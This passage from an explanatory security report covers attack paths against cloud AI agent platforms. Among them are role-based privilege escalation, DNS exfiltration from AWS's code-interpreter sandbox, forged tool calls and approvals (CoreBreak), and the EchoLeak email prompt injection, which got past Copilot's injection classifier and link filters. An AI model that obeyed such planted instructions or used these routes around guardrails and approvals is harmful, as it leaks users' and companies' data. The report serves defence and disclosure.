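| Runtime | Run commands on the Runtime | Yes | The command's text, in a log that AWS creates automatically |
| Harness | The same | Yes | The same |
| Code Interpreter | Start a session and submit code | No | None until the customer sets up log delivery |
| Custom Browser | Start a session and connect to its controls | No | None; AWS records only details of the session |

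The attack in the first row is the most serious. A single permission, InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand, lets anyone who holds it run commands as administrator on the machine where the agent's software runs. The model never receives the command, so neither its training nor a guardrail can stop it. AWS's ready-made "full access" policy for AgentCore includes this permission, as does any policy that allows all AgentCore actions with a wildcard. The attack fails if the customer has set the Runtime to accept only signed login tokens instead of AWS permissions.

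An attacker who finds no useful agent may be able to create one. This requires several more permissions, including PassRole, which lets someone attach a role to a new resource. The attacker can then choose the most powerful role that AgentCore can use, and isn't limited to the roles of existing agents.

BeyondTrust acknowledges that Amazon's ordinary virtual machines have supplied credentials in this way for years. Administrators already know that a person who controls a virtual machine controls its role. They may not realise that permission to use an agent service can amount to the same thing. If user u can run code under roles r₁ to rₙ, the user's real reach is

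P(u) ∪ P(r₁) ∪ … ∪ P(rₙ).

One of those roles may be able to run code under yet another role, so the calculation may have to include that role's permissions too. An insurer that reviews only the policies attached to its analysts would miss this indirect access. It would see that an analyst may use a code interpreter but may not read claims, and would have to check the interpreter's role to discover that the analyst can read claims through the interpreter.

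Such an attack is harder to detect than it should be. By default, CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity, records when an agent is created but not the calls that run code on it. Customers have to turn on a paid category of logging to see who made those calls, and even then CloudTrail omits the code. AWS attributes whatever an attacker does with stolen credentials to the interpreter's role, so if the interpreter normally reads files from storage, an attacker's reads look much the same.

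When Sonrai wrote, AWS offered no way to attach an access list to an AgentCore resource, so customers had to check every identity in the account. Sonrai's complaint about this is now partly out of date, because AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* describes such lists for the Runtime. For code interpreters, Sonrai recommended an organisation-wide rule that denies use of a given interpreter to everyone except the agent that needs it. A developer usually can't set such a rule alone, because whoever administers the company's AWS accounts controls it.

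### Eight paths through Bedrock

XM Cyber also surveyed Bedrock. In an article for The Hacker News, Eli Shparaga listed eight ways an intruder could use AWS permissions to attack a company's AI applications.

| Component | Permission the attacker already holds | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt log | Change the logging settings, or read or delete stored logs | Receives every later prompt, reads old ones, or erases evidence |
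| Sources of a knowledge base | Read the source bucket, or retrieve and decrypt the connector's password | Reads documents without the model, or signs in to a service such as SharePoint |
| Index of a knowledge base | View the knowledge base's settings and obtain its stored credentials | Controls the index, or reads the database behind it |
| Agent | UpdateAgent or CreateAgent, with CreateAgentActionGroup to add tools | Rewrites the agent's instructions or attaches a hostile tool |
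| Function behind an agent's tool | UpdateFunctionCode or PublishLayer, in AWS Lambda | Changes what the tool does when the agent calls it |
| Flow (a fixed sequence of steps) | UpdateFlow | Copies data to the attacker, removes an authorisation check, or substitutes the attacker's encryption key |
| Guardrail | UpdateGuardrail or DeleteGuardrail | Weakens or removes the filter |
| Shared prompt template | UpdatePrompt | Changes the instructions of every application that uses the template |

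All eight start from permissions that the attacker already holds, and the article does not show how an outsider would get them. Some rows therefore describe little or no escalation, such as an attacker who has permission to delete a guardrail or read a bucket and does so.

The list is more useful where a modest permission leads to a much larger one. UpdateFunctionCode is a permission in Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs, and its name has no connection with AI. A developer who maintains the insurer's website might well hold it for the whole account. If the refund tool is a Lambda function, that developer can rewrite it, and the new code runs under the function's role. The tool could then send the money elsewhere even though the model's tool calls were still correct.

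UpdatePrompt poses a similar risk. The insurer's engineers may keep the assistant's standing instructions in a shared template so that they can edit the wording without releasing new software. An attacker with this permission can do the same, and monitoring that looks for new releases won't detect the change. Defences that separate trusted instructions from outside text would also treat the attacker's words as trusted, because they are in the insurer's own template.

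The attack path through an agent's settings concerns Bedrock's older agent service, which AWS has placed in maintenance mode. AWS publishes instructions for moving those agents to the AgentCore Harness. Customers who move their agents should review permissions again, because the Harness introduces the command-running permission that BeyondTrust described.

### Microsoft's agent identities

The published findings on Microsoft mostly concern who can administer an agent's identity or sign in as the agent. They do not show a default role on Foundry with permissions as broad as those Unit 42 found at Google and Amazon.

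Microsoft Entra ID, the directory that holds a company's user and program accounts, gives each application an identity called a service principal. Microsoft built its new identities for agents on the same foundation and added a role, Agent ID Administrator, that was supposed to manage only agents. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* found that a person with this role could make themselves the owner of almost any application's service principal, which let them add a new credential and sign in as the application. In Silverfort's demonstration, a test user took over an application that held the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in the directory.

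This was a mistake in the role's limits. Silverfort reported it on March 1, 2026, and Microsoft finished rolling out a fix to all its clouds on April 9. People with the role can no longer change the owners of applications that aren't agents. Few companies had assigned the role at the time, so probably few were exposed. But Entra's screens had not marked the role as privileged, so an administrator could have assigned it without much thought.

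Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) describes a risk that comes from the design, which Microsoft has not treated as a flaw. Companies create agent identities from a template called a blueprint, and one blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant, meaning each company's own directory. Foundry and Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, both use this system. All of the identities sign in by means of the blueprint's credential. Someone who can add a credential to the blueprint can therefore act as any of its agents, and gains

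P(agent₁) ∪ P(agent₂) ∪ … ∪ P(agentₙ).

Even if the insurer gave its claims assistant and its parking agent separate identities with carefully chosen permissions, a thief with the credential for their shared blueprint could use the permissions of both. Separate blueprints for agents of different importance would limit what a thief could do with one stolen credential.

The design also prevents anyone from attaching a credential to a single agent identity, so an attacker cannot take over an agent the way Silverfort's researchers took over applications. Microsoft bars agents from holding some of the most powerful roles, including Global Administrator, though they may hold Exchange Administrator, which controls a company's email system.

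If the insurer installs an agent made by a software supplier, the supplier keeps the blueprint and its credential. An attacker who breaks into the supplier's directory can then sign in to the insurer's directory as the agent. A week after its first article, Datadog Security Labs demonstrated such an attack with a privileged agent. Datadog compares it to an earlier incident outside AI, Midnight Blizzard, in which attackers used an application registered in one directory to gain elevated privileges in another.

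Tenable's *Microsoft Azure AI/ML Studio Information Disclosure* is closer to the metadata findings at the other two providers. Code on machines in Microsoft's machine-learning studio could query Azure's metadata service directly, although Azure's command-line tool redirected such requests. Tenable rated the issue low severity and had no reason to think it gave access to other customers' data.

### Replacing the default identity

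Most of these researchers and providers recommend giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs. If Unit 42's agent had run under a custom account with access to one bucket, the hostile tool would still have obtained credentials, but those credentials would have worked only on that bucket.

Google also requires developers to hold explicit permission to use a custom service account before they can deploy an agent under it. XM Cyber's minimum permissions for the default service agent did not include an equivalent permission, so someone with no access to storage could use an identity that had extensive access.

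Google suggests giving the custom service account the predefined Agent Platform User role, but Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* warns that predefined roles often contain more permissions than customers need and recommends writing custom ones. According to Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents*, an agent can access whatever its service account can, so if the insurer puts five agents under one custom account, each can reach everything that any of them needs. For custom training and deployed models, Google caps custom accounts at 20 per project, region and service. Batch jobs, which send a model many requests at once, still use Google's service agent to read and write data, even if the customer has configured a custom account.

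Agent Identity avoids the sharing, and its tokens work only on the agent's own machine. Customers can remove that restriction to let agents share tokens, though Google strongly discourages this in *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*. The restriction would have stopped Unit 42's researchers from using the extracted credentials elsewhere. A hostile tool on the agent's machine could still read files and include them in its reply, so the identity's permissions matter as much as before.

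On AWS, the simplest remedy is to run the code interpreter or custom browser without a role, so that its metadata service has no credentials to return. The insurer's interpreter only adds up payments that the agent has already fetched, so it needs no access to AWS. If an agent needs something from AWS, Sonrai suggests putting the operation into a small fixed function that the agent calls through AgentCore Gateway. The developer then decides what the function can do, and the agent supplies only the claim number. The function's code becomes a target itself, as XM Cyber's table shows, but the insurer can restrict who may edit it.

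The Runtime and the Harness can't run without a role, so BeyondTrust recommends narrowing those roles and denying permission to run commands across the organisation, except for named staff. It also recommends checking who holds PassRole for any role that AgentCore may use.

Under Microsoft's July 2026 advice, an agent can keep a minimal role and receive stronger permissions only for the task that requires them. Those permissions should expire, because temporary access otherwise tends to become permanent. Microsoft also warns against reviewing each permission alone. An agent with access to email, files and a ticketing system may look harmless in each system, but the combination lets it find a confidential file and send it to someone.

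None of this removes the permissions that the agent needs for its job. The claims assistant has to read claims and start refunds, so an attacker who controls it can do both, even under a carefully written role. The insurer has to limit those actions with checks outside the role, such as the customer's token, the cap on refunds and the rule about destination accounts.

A separate identity is also useful after an attack. Microsoft tells companies to give every agent a named owner and to practise disabling its identity before they need to. If the parking agent has its own identity, the insurer can disable it within minutes and lose only the answers about parking. If the parking agent and the claims assistant share Google's default service agent, removing the service agent's permissions would stop both.

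## Researchers' demonstrations: broken isolation and forged tool calls

The insurer can write a narrow role for its agent, but it can't build the sandbox that confines the agent's code or the service that checks whether a tool call is genuine. It relies on the provider's description of both. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that such boundaries failed in Amazon's code interpreter, in agent software from Amazon and Google, and in Microsoft's office assistant. The providers have since fixed everything described below except one behaviour, which AWS chose to document and leave in place.

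### A sandbox that could still look up names

AWS originally described the sandbox mode of AgentCore's code interpreter as providing "complete isolation with no external access". The insurer's interpreter only adds up payments, so sandbox mode would have seemed the obvious choice.

BeyondTrust (2026) found that code in the sandbox could still make DNS lookups, which find the numeric address for a domain name. When the researchers' code tried to contact one of their servers, the connection failed, as AWS had promised, but the researchers had already received the lookup for the server's name.

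A DNS lookup can carry data out of the sandbox. No single server holds every name, so a resolver passes the query along until it reaches the server responsible for the domain, which the domain's owner can run. If code in the sandbox looks up a name that begins with a customer's policy number and ends in an attacker's domain, the attacker's server receives the policy number, even if the lookup returns nothing useful. Sending a longer file takes more lookups. The answers can also carry data, so an attacker can send instructions into the sandbox.

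BeyondTrust built such a two-way channel and used it to control an interpreter interactively. The demonstration began with a spreadsheet containing hidden instructions. A model that read the file would write analysis code that also contacted the researchers' server. Through the channel, the researchers listed the storage buckets in their test account and read made-up customer records, keys and revenue figures.

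An attacker needed a way to run code in the interpreter and a role that could read valuable data. The code could come from prompt injection or from a tampered package among the interpreter's more than 270 third-party dependencies. If the insurer's interpreter had had no role, the attacker could have taken only the data the agent sent it, such as the payments on one claim. BeyondTrust praised the separation between customers' machines, which was not at fault.

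Unit 42 found the same gap independently. The metadata service gave the machine a web address for uploading logs to Amazon's S3 storage. Using that address required a name lookup, so the researchers tried names unrelated to Amazon, and those lookups worked too. They argue that the word "sandbox" made the gap more dangerous, because customers who trusted it often attached powerful roles that they would never have given to an interpreter with internet access. They don't give figures for how often customers did this.

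Unit 42 also found that the metadata service returned credentials in response to a simple web request, without requiring a session token. This made little difference in the interpreter, where code can fetch a token for itself. It was more serious in the Runtime, which runs the agent's own software, because a common web flaw lets an outsider make a server fetch an address the outsider chooses. The token requirement is meant to stop such requests from obtaining credentials. Since February 14, 2026, AWS has required the token for all newly deployed agents.

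### Seven months to a lasting fix

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1, 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the gap; AWS reproduces it three days later |
| October 20 | BeyondTrust submits its interactive channel; AWS reproduces that as well |
| November 1 | AWS deploys a fix |
| November 17 | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has withdrawn the fix; Unit 42 reports the same gap |
| December 23 | AWS decides to change its documentation instead |
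| March 16, 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes |
| April 15 | AWS blocks the channel |

AWS attributed the withdrawal to "other factors" and at first promised a more robust solution. In December it rated the severity at 7.5 out of 10 and sent the researcher a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop. The Hacker News noted in March that the gap had no CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to track a flaw.

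Many pages still describe the gap as open. OECD's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, refers to AWS's decision not to patch it. Even BeyondTrust's article, which has the April update at the top, keeps further down the older statement that AWS won't fix the problem.

The update is right. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* (Gebala, 2026) reports an April 26 test of sandbox mode in which lookups of outside names failed, lookups of Amazon's names succeeded, and only S3 accepted a connection. Gebala believes AWS had already tightened the sandbox by April 7, when Unit 42 published, but a single test 19 days later can't establish that. The result is equally consistent with BeyondTrust's date.

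### Private networks need a DNS filter as well

While sandbox mode leaked, AWS told customers who needed full isolation to use VPC mode, which connects the interpreter to the customer's own private network (a "virtual private cloud"). This takes more work because the customer has to choose the subnets, write the firewall rules and set up private connections to any AWS services the code needs, according to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC*. In VPC mode, the interpreter has no internet access by default.

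Gebala tested VPC mode by running an interpreter in a private network with no route to the internet. Connections to outside servers failed, but DNS lookups of outside names succeeded, because Amazon's resolver inside the network will look up any name on request. Gebala did not set up a hostile server to prove that data could leave, but BeyondTrust and Unit 42 had used the same kind of lookups. A customer who moved to VPC mode on AWS's advice and took no further steps would still have been exposed to the leak. Since April 15, that customer has been more exposed to it than one who stayed in sandbox mode.

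The remedy is a DNS filter. AWS sells one, Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall, and recommended using it with VPC mode. Gebala allowed lookups of Amazon's domain names, blocked all others and repeated the test. The outside lookup now failed, but the interpreter could still reach the AWS service it needed.

| Network mode | Lookups of outside names | Direct connections |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Anywhere |
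| Sandbox, before April 15, 2026 | Yes | S3 only |
| Sandbox, since April 15, 2026 | No | S3 only |
| VPC without a DNS filter | Yes | Only where the customer has provided a route |
| VPC with a DNS filter that allows only Amazon's names | No | Only where the customer has provided a route |

A DNS filter can't replace the network rules. AWS's *Network architecture*, which documents a sample design, notes that the filter doesn't block connections made directly to an IP address, since these need no lookup. If the rules allow S3 and the interpreter's role can write to any bucket, code in the sandbox might also copy files to a bucket the attacker owns. Gebala describes this attack but did not test it. The insurer can prevent it by limiting the role to named buckets.

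AWS now publishes an automatic compliance check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, that flags any custom interpreter in public or sandbox mode. It looks only at the mode, so it would pass an interpreter on a private network with no DNS filter. It also covers only interpreters that customers create, not the ready-made one that AWS supplies. Gebala found that the ready-made interpreter was also missing from the list that AWS's interface returns to auditing scripts. An insurer could therefore pass the check while its agents used an interpreter that had not been checked.

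### CoreBreak: tool calls that no model wrote

An agent's software is supposed to run only tool calls that the model has written and, for sensitive tools, that a person has approved. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of the company Stealth, showed that several products did not verify this. The software checked that its input had the format of a tool call or an approval, but not where the input came from. Ingber and Ivgi named this pattern CoreBreak. Veracode's *Who Authorized That Tool Call?* emphasises that it is separate from prompt injection. The attacker does not need to mislead the model, which in some cases never runs, so a guardrail around the model has nothing to inspect.

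Suppose the insurer's website keeps the conversation in the customer's browser and sends the whole list of messages to the agent each time she writes. She can edit what her browser sends. If she adds a final message formatted as a tool call for a refund, vulnerable software will treat it as a pending call and run it.

AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) describes a flaw in the AgentCore harness, Amazon's ready-made agent. A caller could place a tool call in the last message of a request, and the harness would run it without consulting the model. The caller had to be authenticated and could reach only the tools that the customer had connected to that harness. AWS now rejects such messages before they reach the agent.

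Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) had a flaw in how it handled approvals. ADK lets a developer mark a tool as requiring confirmation. The insurer might mark its refund tool, so that the agent pauses until an employee reviews a $250 refund and clicks "Approve". The agent then reads the approval from the session history and continues. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), the software did not check that the tool belonged to that agent, that it required confirmation, or that the approved arguments matched the original call. Someone able to write to the session history could therefore forge an approval for a $5,000 refund that no employee had seen.

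The Hacker News (2026) interviewed Ingber and Ivgi and described the conditions and fixes, including those for Vercel, whose software connects coding agents to other tools.

| Product | Identifier and severity | What the attacker needed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore harness | CVE-2026-18830, 8.6 | An authenticated account that could call the harness | AWS fixed the service by July 31, 2026; customers need do nothing |
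| Google ADK for Python, forged approvals | CVE-2026-18236, 9.3 | A way to write to the session history | Version 2.5.0, July 16, 2026 |
| Google ADK for Python, forged tool calls | None | A way to send structured messages to an agent in "resumable" mode, which is off by default | Version 2.5.0 |
| Vercel's harness for Codex | CVE-2026-64650, 6.3 | Untrusted code already running in a Linux sandbox | Version 1.0.29, July 10, 2026 |
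| Vercel's harness for OpenCode | CVE-2026-64651, 6.3 | The same | Version 1.0.28, July 10, 2026 |

Customers have to install Google's and Vercel's fixes themselves, because they run that software on their own machines or inside their own agents.

The severity scores are a poor guide to any one company's risk. Google's score of 9.3 is based on an attack that requires no privileges or special conditions, but the attacker must be able to write to the session history. If a company keeps that history in a database that only its own server can change, an outsider first has to break into the server, whereas any customer could carry out the attack if the company accepts the history from the browser. The published records contain no information on whether anyone used these flaws against a live system before the fixes.

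### Approving one exact call

Older versions of Google's and Vercel's software treated an approval as general permission, but both now tie it to one call. Google's software compares each approval with the tool and arguments recorded in the session. Vercel's accepts a request only if it matches a short-lived, single-use authorisation for the exact call the model produced.

A cryptographic code can do the same when the approval has to pass through a browser or another place where someone could alter it. When the model produces a call, the agent's software gives it a number n and computes

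t = HMAC(K, (n, tool, arguments, expiry time)),

where K is a secret key and HMAC is a standard function whose result nobody can work out without the key. Before it runs the tool, the software recomputes t from the call it has received, checks the expiry time and marks n as used. If someone has changed the amount or the account number, the codes differ and the refund fails. If someone submits the same approval twice, n has already been used up. Vercel's AI SDK 7 offers approvals signed with HMAC, but developers have to turn them on. Vercel had strengthened this part of its software in June, in a change that credits Anthropic's Claude and Anthropic's security team.

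A valid code proves that the call is the one the model produced, but not that the call is justified. If the plumber's invoice leads the model to request a refund to the plumber's account, the software will sign that call like any other, and the employee who approves it has to notice the wrong account. The insurer therefore still needs the refund cap and its other limits at the tool. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* explains that guardrails on the model don't cover the data an agent exchanges with its tools, and shows developers how to add checks there.

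### The shortcut that AWS kept

AWS also maintains Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents. Ingber and Ivgi say the AgentCore harness is built on it. In the Python version, if the latest message in the history contains a tool call, the agent runs that tool without calling the model. In April 2026, someone proposed removing this shortcut and warned about injected tool calls. The project closed the proposal on June 19 without adopting it, and The Hacker News found the shortcut still in the code on August 5.

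AWS told Ingber and Ivgi that the behaviour falls on the customer's side of the shared responsibility model, and it documented the risk. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* tells developers to build the history from their own application and never from input that a caller can influence. Developers who have to accept outside history should remove tool calls from the end of it until the last message contains none, since deleting one message can leave another with a tool call at the end. Even then, a forged tool result earlier in the history can mislead the model, for instance by stating that the insurer has already confirmed a double charge.

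Many Strands applications are safe without changes. If a program accepts only plain text from its users and stores the history itself, an outsider cannot insert a tool call.

### EchoLeak: an email that Copilot obeyed

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. Only employees can open it, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot searches the mailbox. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how an email could make Copilot disclose data. Ravia's team, Aim Labs, discovered the vulnerability and had to get past several protections.

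| Protection | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier looks for injected instructions | The email addressed its human reader and never mentioned AI |
| Copilot removes links to outside websites | The filter missed a less common way of writing links |
| The browser loads images only from approved addresses | An approved Microsoft Teams address would fetch outside addresses on request |

The email told its reader to put the most sensitive information available into the address of an image. Copilot did so in its answer, and the browser automatically tried to load the image. That request carried the information out, much as the lookups had in Amazon's sandbox. The employee didn't have to click anything or even open the email.

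The attack worked only if the employee asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. Aim Labs made this more likely by writing a long email with sections on common topics such as staff leave, so that once the email was split up, its parts would match many different questions. The attack could take whatever was then in Copilot's context, including the earlier conversation and any documents it had just fetched.

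Aim Labs reported the problem in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. It became public on June 11 as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated it critical, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives a severity of 9.3 and reports no evidence of malicious use.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack of the same name as the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to steal data from an AI system in production. That goes too far, since Microsoft says no customer lost anything. Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. It was new in that it worked without the user clicking anything, in a product that large companies use every day.

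Willison places the attack in a pattern he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. An email assistant can't avoid the first two, so the best defense is to restrict how data can be sent out. Reddy and Gujral recommend stricter rules on which addresses the browser may contact. They also recommend that Copilot label outside text, though models don't reliably follow such labels.

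### The dispute over responsibility

Nobody disputes that Microsoft had to fix EchoLeak, and it did so in its own service. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented it. The disagreement is over who is responsible for fixing AWS's sandbox and the Strands shortcut.

AWS told BeyondTrust that its services were "operating as expected" and that the three network modes suit different needs. Public mode is for development and testing. Sandbox mode needs almost no setup and can reach S3, which BeyondTrust itself says was a key requirement for customers. VPC mode is for customers who want control over every connection. A machine can't reach S3 without looking up S3's name, so AWS had a reason to leave DNS on. Changing a service that customers depend on also carries risks. AWS has not said what "other factors" led it to withdraw the fix in November, but broken customer systems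 would be an ordinary reason. Customers also decide what data the interpreter's role can read, and AWS can't know whether a given role needs access to the payroll bucket.

The case is even stronger for Strands, a toolkit that runs inside the developer's own program and can't determine whether a message came from that program's database or from a stranger's browser. Database software likewise trusts the program that calls it, and this isn't generally considered a flaw. Some developers may also rely on the shortcut to resume an agent that stopped halfway, so removing it could break their applications.

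The researchers can reply that AWS's description of the sandbox was false when customers relied on it. Customers can't take responsibility for a risk that the manual rules out. A correction months later does little to help an engineer who read the manual once, chose sandbox mode and attached a powerful role. AWS's starter toolkit made a powerful role more likely by creating a broad one that the interpreter could also use. AWS's positions are also hard to reconcile. It scored the gap at 7.5 and then called it expected behaviour. It recommended sandbox mode as "ideal for production workloads" that use S3, but its compliance check marks the same mode as a failure.

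The argument from compatibility became much weaker on April 15. Gebala's test shows a sandbox that looks up Amazon's names, connects to S3 and refuses everything else, so S3 never required lookups of outside names. The gap was therefore avoidable, although AWS may have needed time to build this safely.

On Strands, critics can point out that AWS blocked the same kind of message in its own harness and gave the flaw a CVE number. AWS has also accepted responsibility for open-source code in another case. Its *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) concerns a Strands tool for making web requests. Operators could restrict a password or key to approved websites, but the tool also exposed a proxy setting that the model could control. AWS might answer that this tool failed to enforce a restriction it offered, whereas Strands never offered to check who wrote a tool call. That distinction is reasonable, but by the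 same standard AWS was at fault for the sandbox, which offered isolation and did not provide it.

A fair test of responsibility is whether a careful customer who followed the documentation at the time would have been safe. Before AWS changed its description of the sandbox, such a customer was not safe, and AWS was responsible. After the change, customers could protect themselves if they noticed it and added a DNS filter to the private network. Strands passes the test now that the warning exists, but only for developers who read it. It would be safer if it refused tool calls of unknown origin by default and let developers who need the shortcut turn it on.

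Some outside experts put less weight on fault. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told Infosecurity Magazine (*Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*) that the lesson is that perimeter controls are not enough for agents that run code, rather than that AWS shipped a bug. For the insurer, that means choosing the interpreter's role on the assumption that the sandbox might leak.

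The insurer can also run its own test of the sandbox. Gebala's work on all three modes took six hours and cost eight cents. To find this particular leak, the insurer would only need to try looking up one outside name from inside its own interpreter, and repeat the test whenever somebody changes the network settings.

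## Outside measurements of what happens to prompts

The insurer can test a sandbox from inside its own account, but it can't inspect the machines that run a rented model. Once a prompt with a customer's name and bank details reaches the provider, the insurer has to rely on the contract. Researchers have tested such contracts from outside the provider by planting secrets in prompts, timing responses and recording encrypted traffic.

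### What the terms promise

In 2025, the three large cloud providers all promised not to train foundation models on customers' prompts without permission, but their terms on storage differed.

AWS said that Bedrock did not store prompts or answers, and that model makers could not access the accounts where AWS ran their models. The insurer decides whether to keep a separate prompt log in its own account.

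Microsoft could keep prompts to its OpenAI models and their answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and authorised employees could read flagged ones. Customers could apply for an exemption. Google kept recent inputs and outputs in memory for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests, unless the customer turned this off. It also logged some customers' prompts to look for abuse.

Zero data retention (ZDR) means a provider does not routinely store prompts and responses after processing them. ZDR often has exceptions for particular features. For example, Google stored prompts for 30 days when the model used Google Search to support its answers, even if the customer had arranged everything else for zero retention. Saved conversations, uploaded files and batch jobs also need storage to work. The insurer has to check the current terms for each feature it uses.

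Even a zero-data-retention (ZDR) promise without exceptions covers only storage. The provider's machines must process the prompt to answer it, and an intruder on those machines can copy it before anyone deletes it.

### A different secret in every prompt

From July to November 2026, a team at the industrial security company Dragos tested what happens to prompts. HD Moore, the company's chief research officer, published the results on November 19. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports three break-ins at providers, theft of prompts, and zero-data-retention (ZDR) settings that providers ignored.

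The team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained fake secrets that existed nowhere else, such as a web link, a password or an AWS key. Security teams call these canary tokens. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that the AWS keys worked, but only opened empty accounts where the team logged every action.

Nobody could plausibly guess such a key, so anyone who used one had obtained it from the prompt or a copy of it. The team had recorded which model, gateway and privacy setting went with each key, so a single login attempt was enough to identify the request that had leaked.

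Moore's team could not always tell which company was responsible for a leak, because a prompt can pass through several. OpenRouter, a large gateway, forwards each request to one of many hosts, the companies that run the models, and some hosts forward it again. To trace these routes, the team included in each request the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own internet address. The team also sent slightly faulty requests. Each gateway wraps the next system's error message in its own, so the message that comes back shows the chain. The team traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system that it could not identify.

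Several leaks together can narrow down the source. Let Rᵢ be the set of companies that handled leaked prompt i. If one company leaked all n prompts, it must belong to

R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ.

If a prompt leaks after passing through a gateway, a host and the model's maker, any of the three could have leaked it. If a second prompt leaks after passing through a different gateway and host but the same maker, the maker is the only remaining suspect. The evidence against the maker is stronger if prompts to the same model never leak when another company runs it.

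### Break-ins at three hosts

Attackers were taking data from three hosts, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest incident dates from mid-July. In the largest, someone stole a couple of hundred AWS keys. The team had sent each key once, to one host, during a few short windows in late October, and the thief took every request sent in those windows.

Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran. Moore's team infers from this that the attacker was copying requests where they entered the host's systems, though no host has confirmed this. If the team is right, a ZDR setting could not have protected those prompts, because they were stolen before the host decided what to store. In the other two break-ins, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR flag, which Moore says doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

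The attackers tested some keys within hours. They searched the empty accounts for files and passwords, tried to switch on Bedrock models at the account holder's expense, and made tens of thousands of requests to AWS in all. Secrets that the team sent to two different hosts turned up on one rented server, so the same attacker had probably broken into both. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* notes that the hosts processed the test prompts alongside real customers' requests, which the attackers almost certainly copied too.

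On November 22, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the gateway had dropped three hosts, notified customers who might be affected, and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. An endpoint is one host's entry point for one model. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter named the hosts. OpenRouter's announcement links to security notices from Together AI, Phala and Novita. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* says these are the three companies OpenRouter dropped, but OpenRouter has not confirmed this. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) concerns some of the prompts customers sent in June and July. ENTER.CO summarises all three notices, which describe quite different failures.

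| Company | What went wrong | Prompts affected | Would deleting prompts after use have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts | Three models, June and July | Yes |
| Phala | An attacker compromised a server that was processing requests | One DeepSeek model, October 21–22 and possibly until November 8 | Not if the attacker copied prompts as they arrived |
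| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests to MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, instead of Novita's own machines | Some requests for MiniMax models, May 28 to November 11 | Only if MiniMax had deleted them as well |

Novita's notice describes a mistake, not a break-in, so the three notices don't simply correspond to Dragos's three break-ins. But they do show how little a retention promise covers, since it would clearly have prevented only the first of these failures.

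### Resellers who read the traffic

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On an open marketplace for model access, which Dragos did not name, each request goes to the cheapest seller. Some sellers offered very low prices, turned on the ordinary logging feature and read what customers sent. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One seller, on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed them by hand into a Dragos test server.

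A customer could end up on the marketplace without choosing it. The team found one gateway that was quietly forwarding some of its traffic there. The gateway's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped doing this.

If the insurer's gateway picks the cheapest route for each request, the flooded-kitchen claim could end up on a stranger's home computer, where the stranger could read it without attacking anything.

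### MiniMax and the links

Moore's third finding concerned a Chinese laboratory that his post did not name. He later told Reuters it was MiniMax, according to The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*. Between July and October, the laboratory's systems fetched the secret links from more than half of the prompts that the team sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds among prompts marked ZDR or "no data collection", so the privacy settings had no visible effect.

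Links that the team had sent through different companies were opened from one internet connection in Singapore two or three days later. This happened only when a request reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran MiniMax's models independently. That comparison is the experiment's best evidence about where a leak occurred. Atlas Cloud, an American reseller, reached the same conclusion from its own records. It had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to avoid having its customers' data processed in China.

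MiniMax responded on November 24 that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, logged them and automatically opened some to check for threats. It said it had kept no full conversations and had since deleted the links. It also said it had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) adds that these requests included some that OpenRouter's report had identified as ZDR.

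Automatic scanning would explain the regular visits from Singapore. It is a less convincing explanation for the visits to one link that someone posted in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the team had sent it. Three desktops and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it had access to a stored copy. KBY Technologies thinks this was a copy of the full prompt, but a log of links would have been enough. An employee investigating Dragos's complaint might have searched such a log for the eight characters and pasted the result into a chat.

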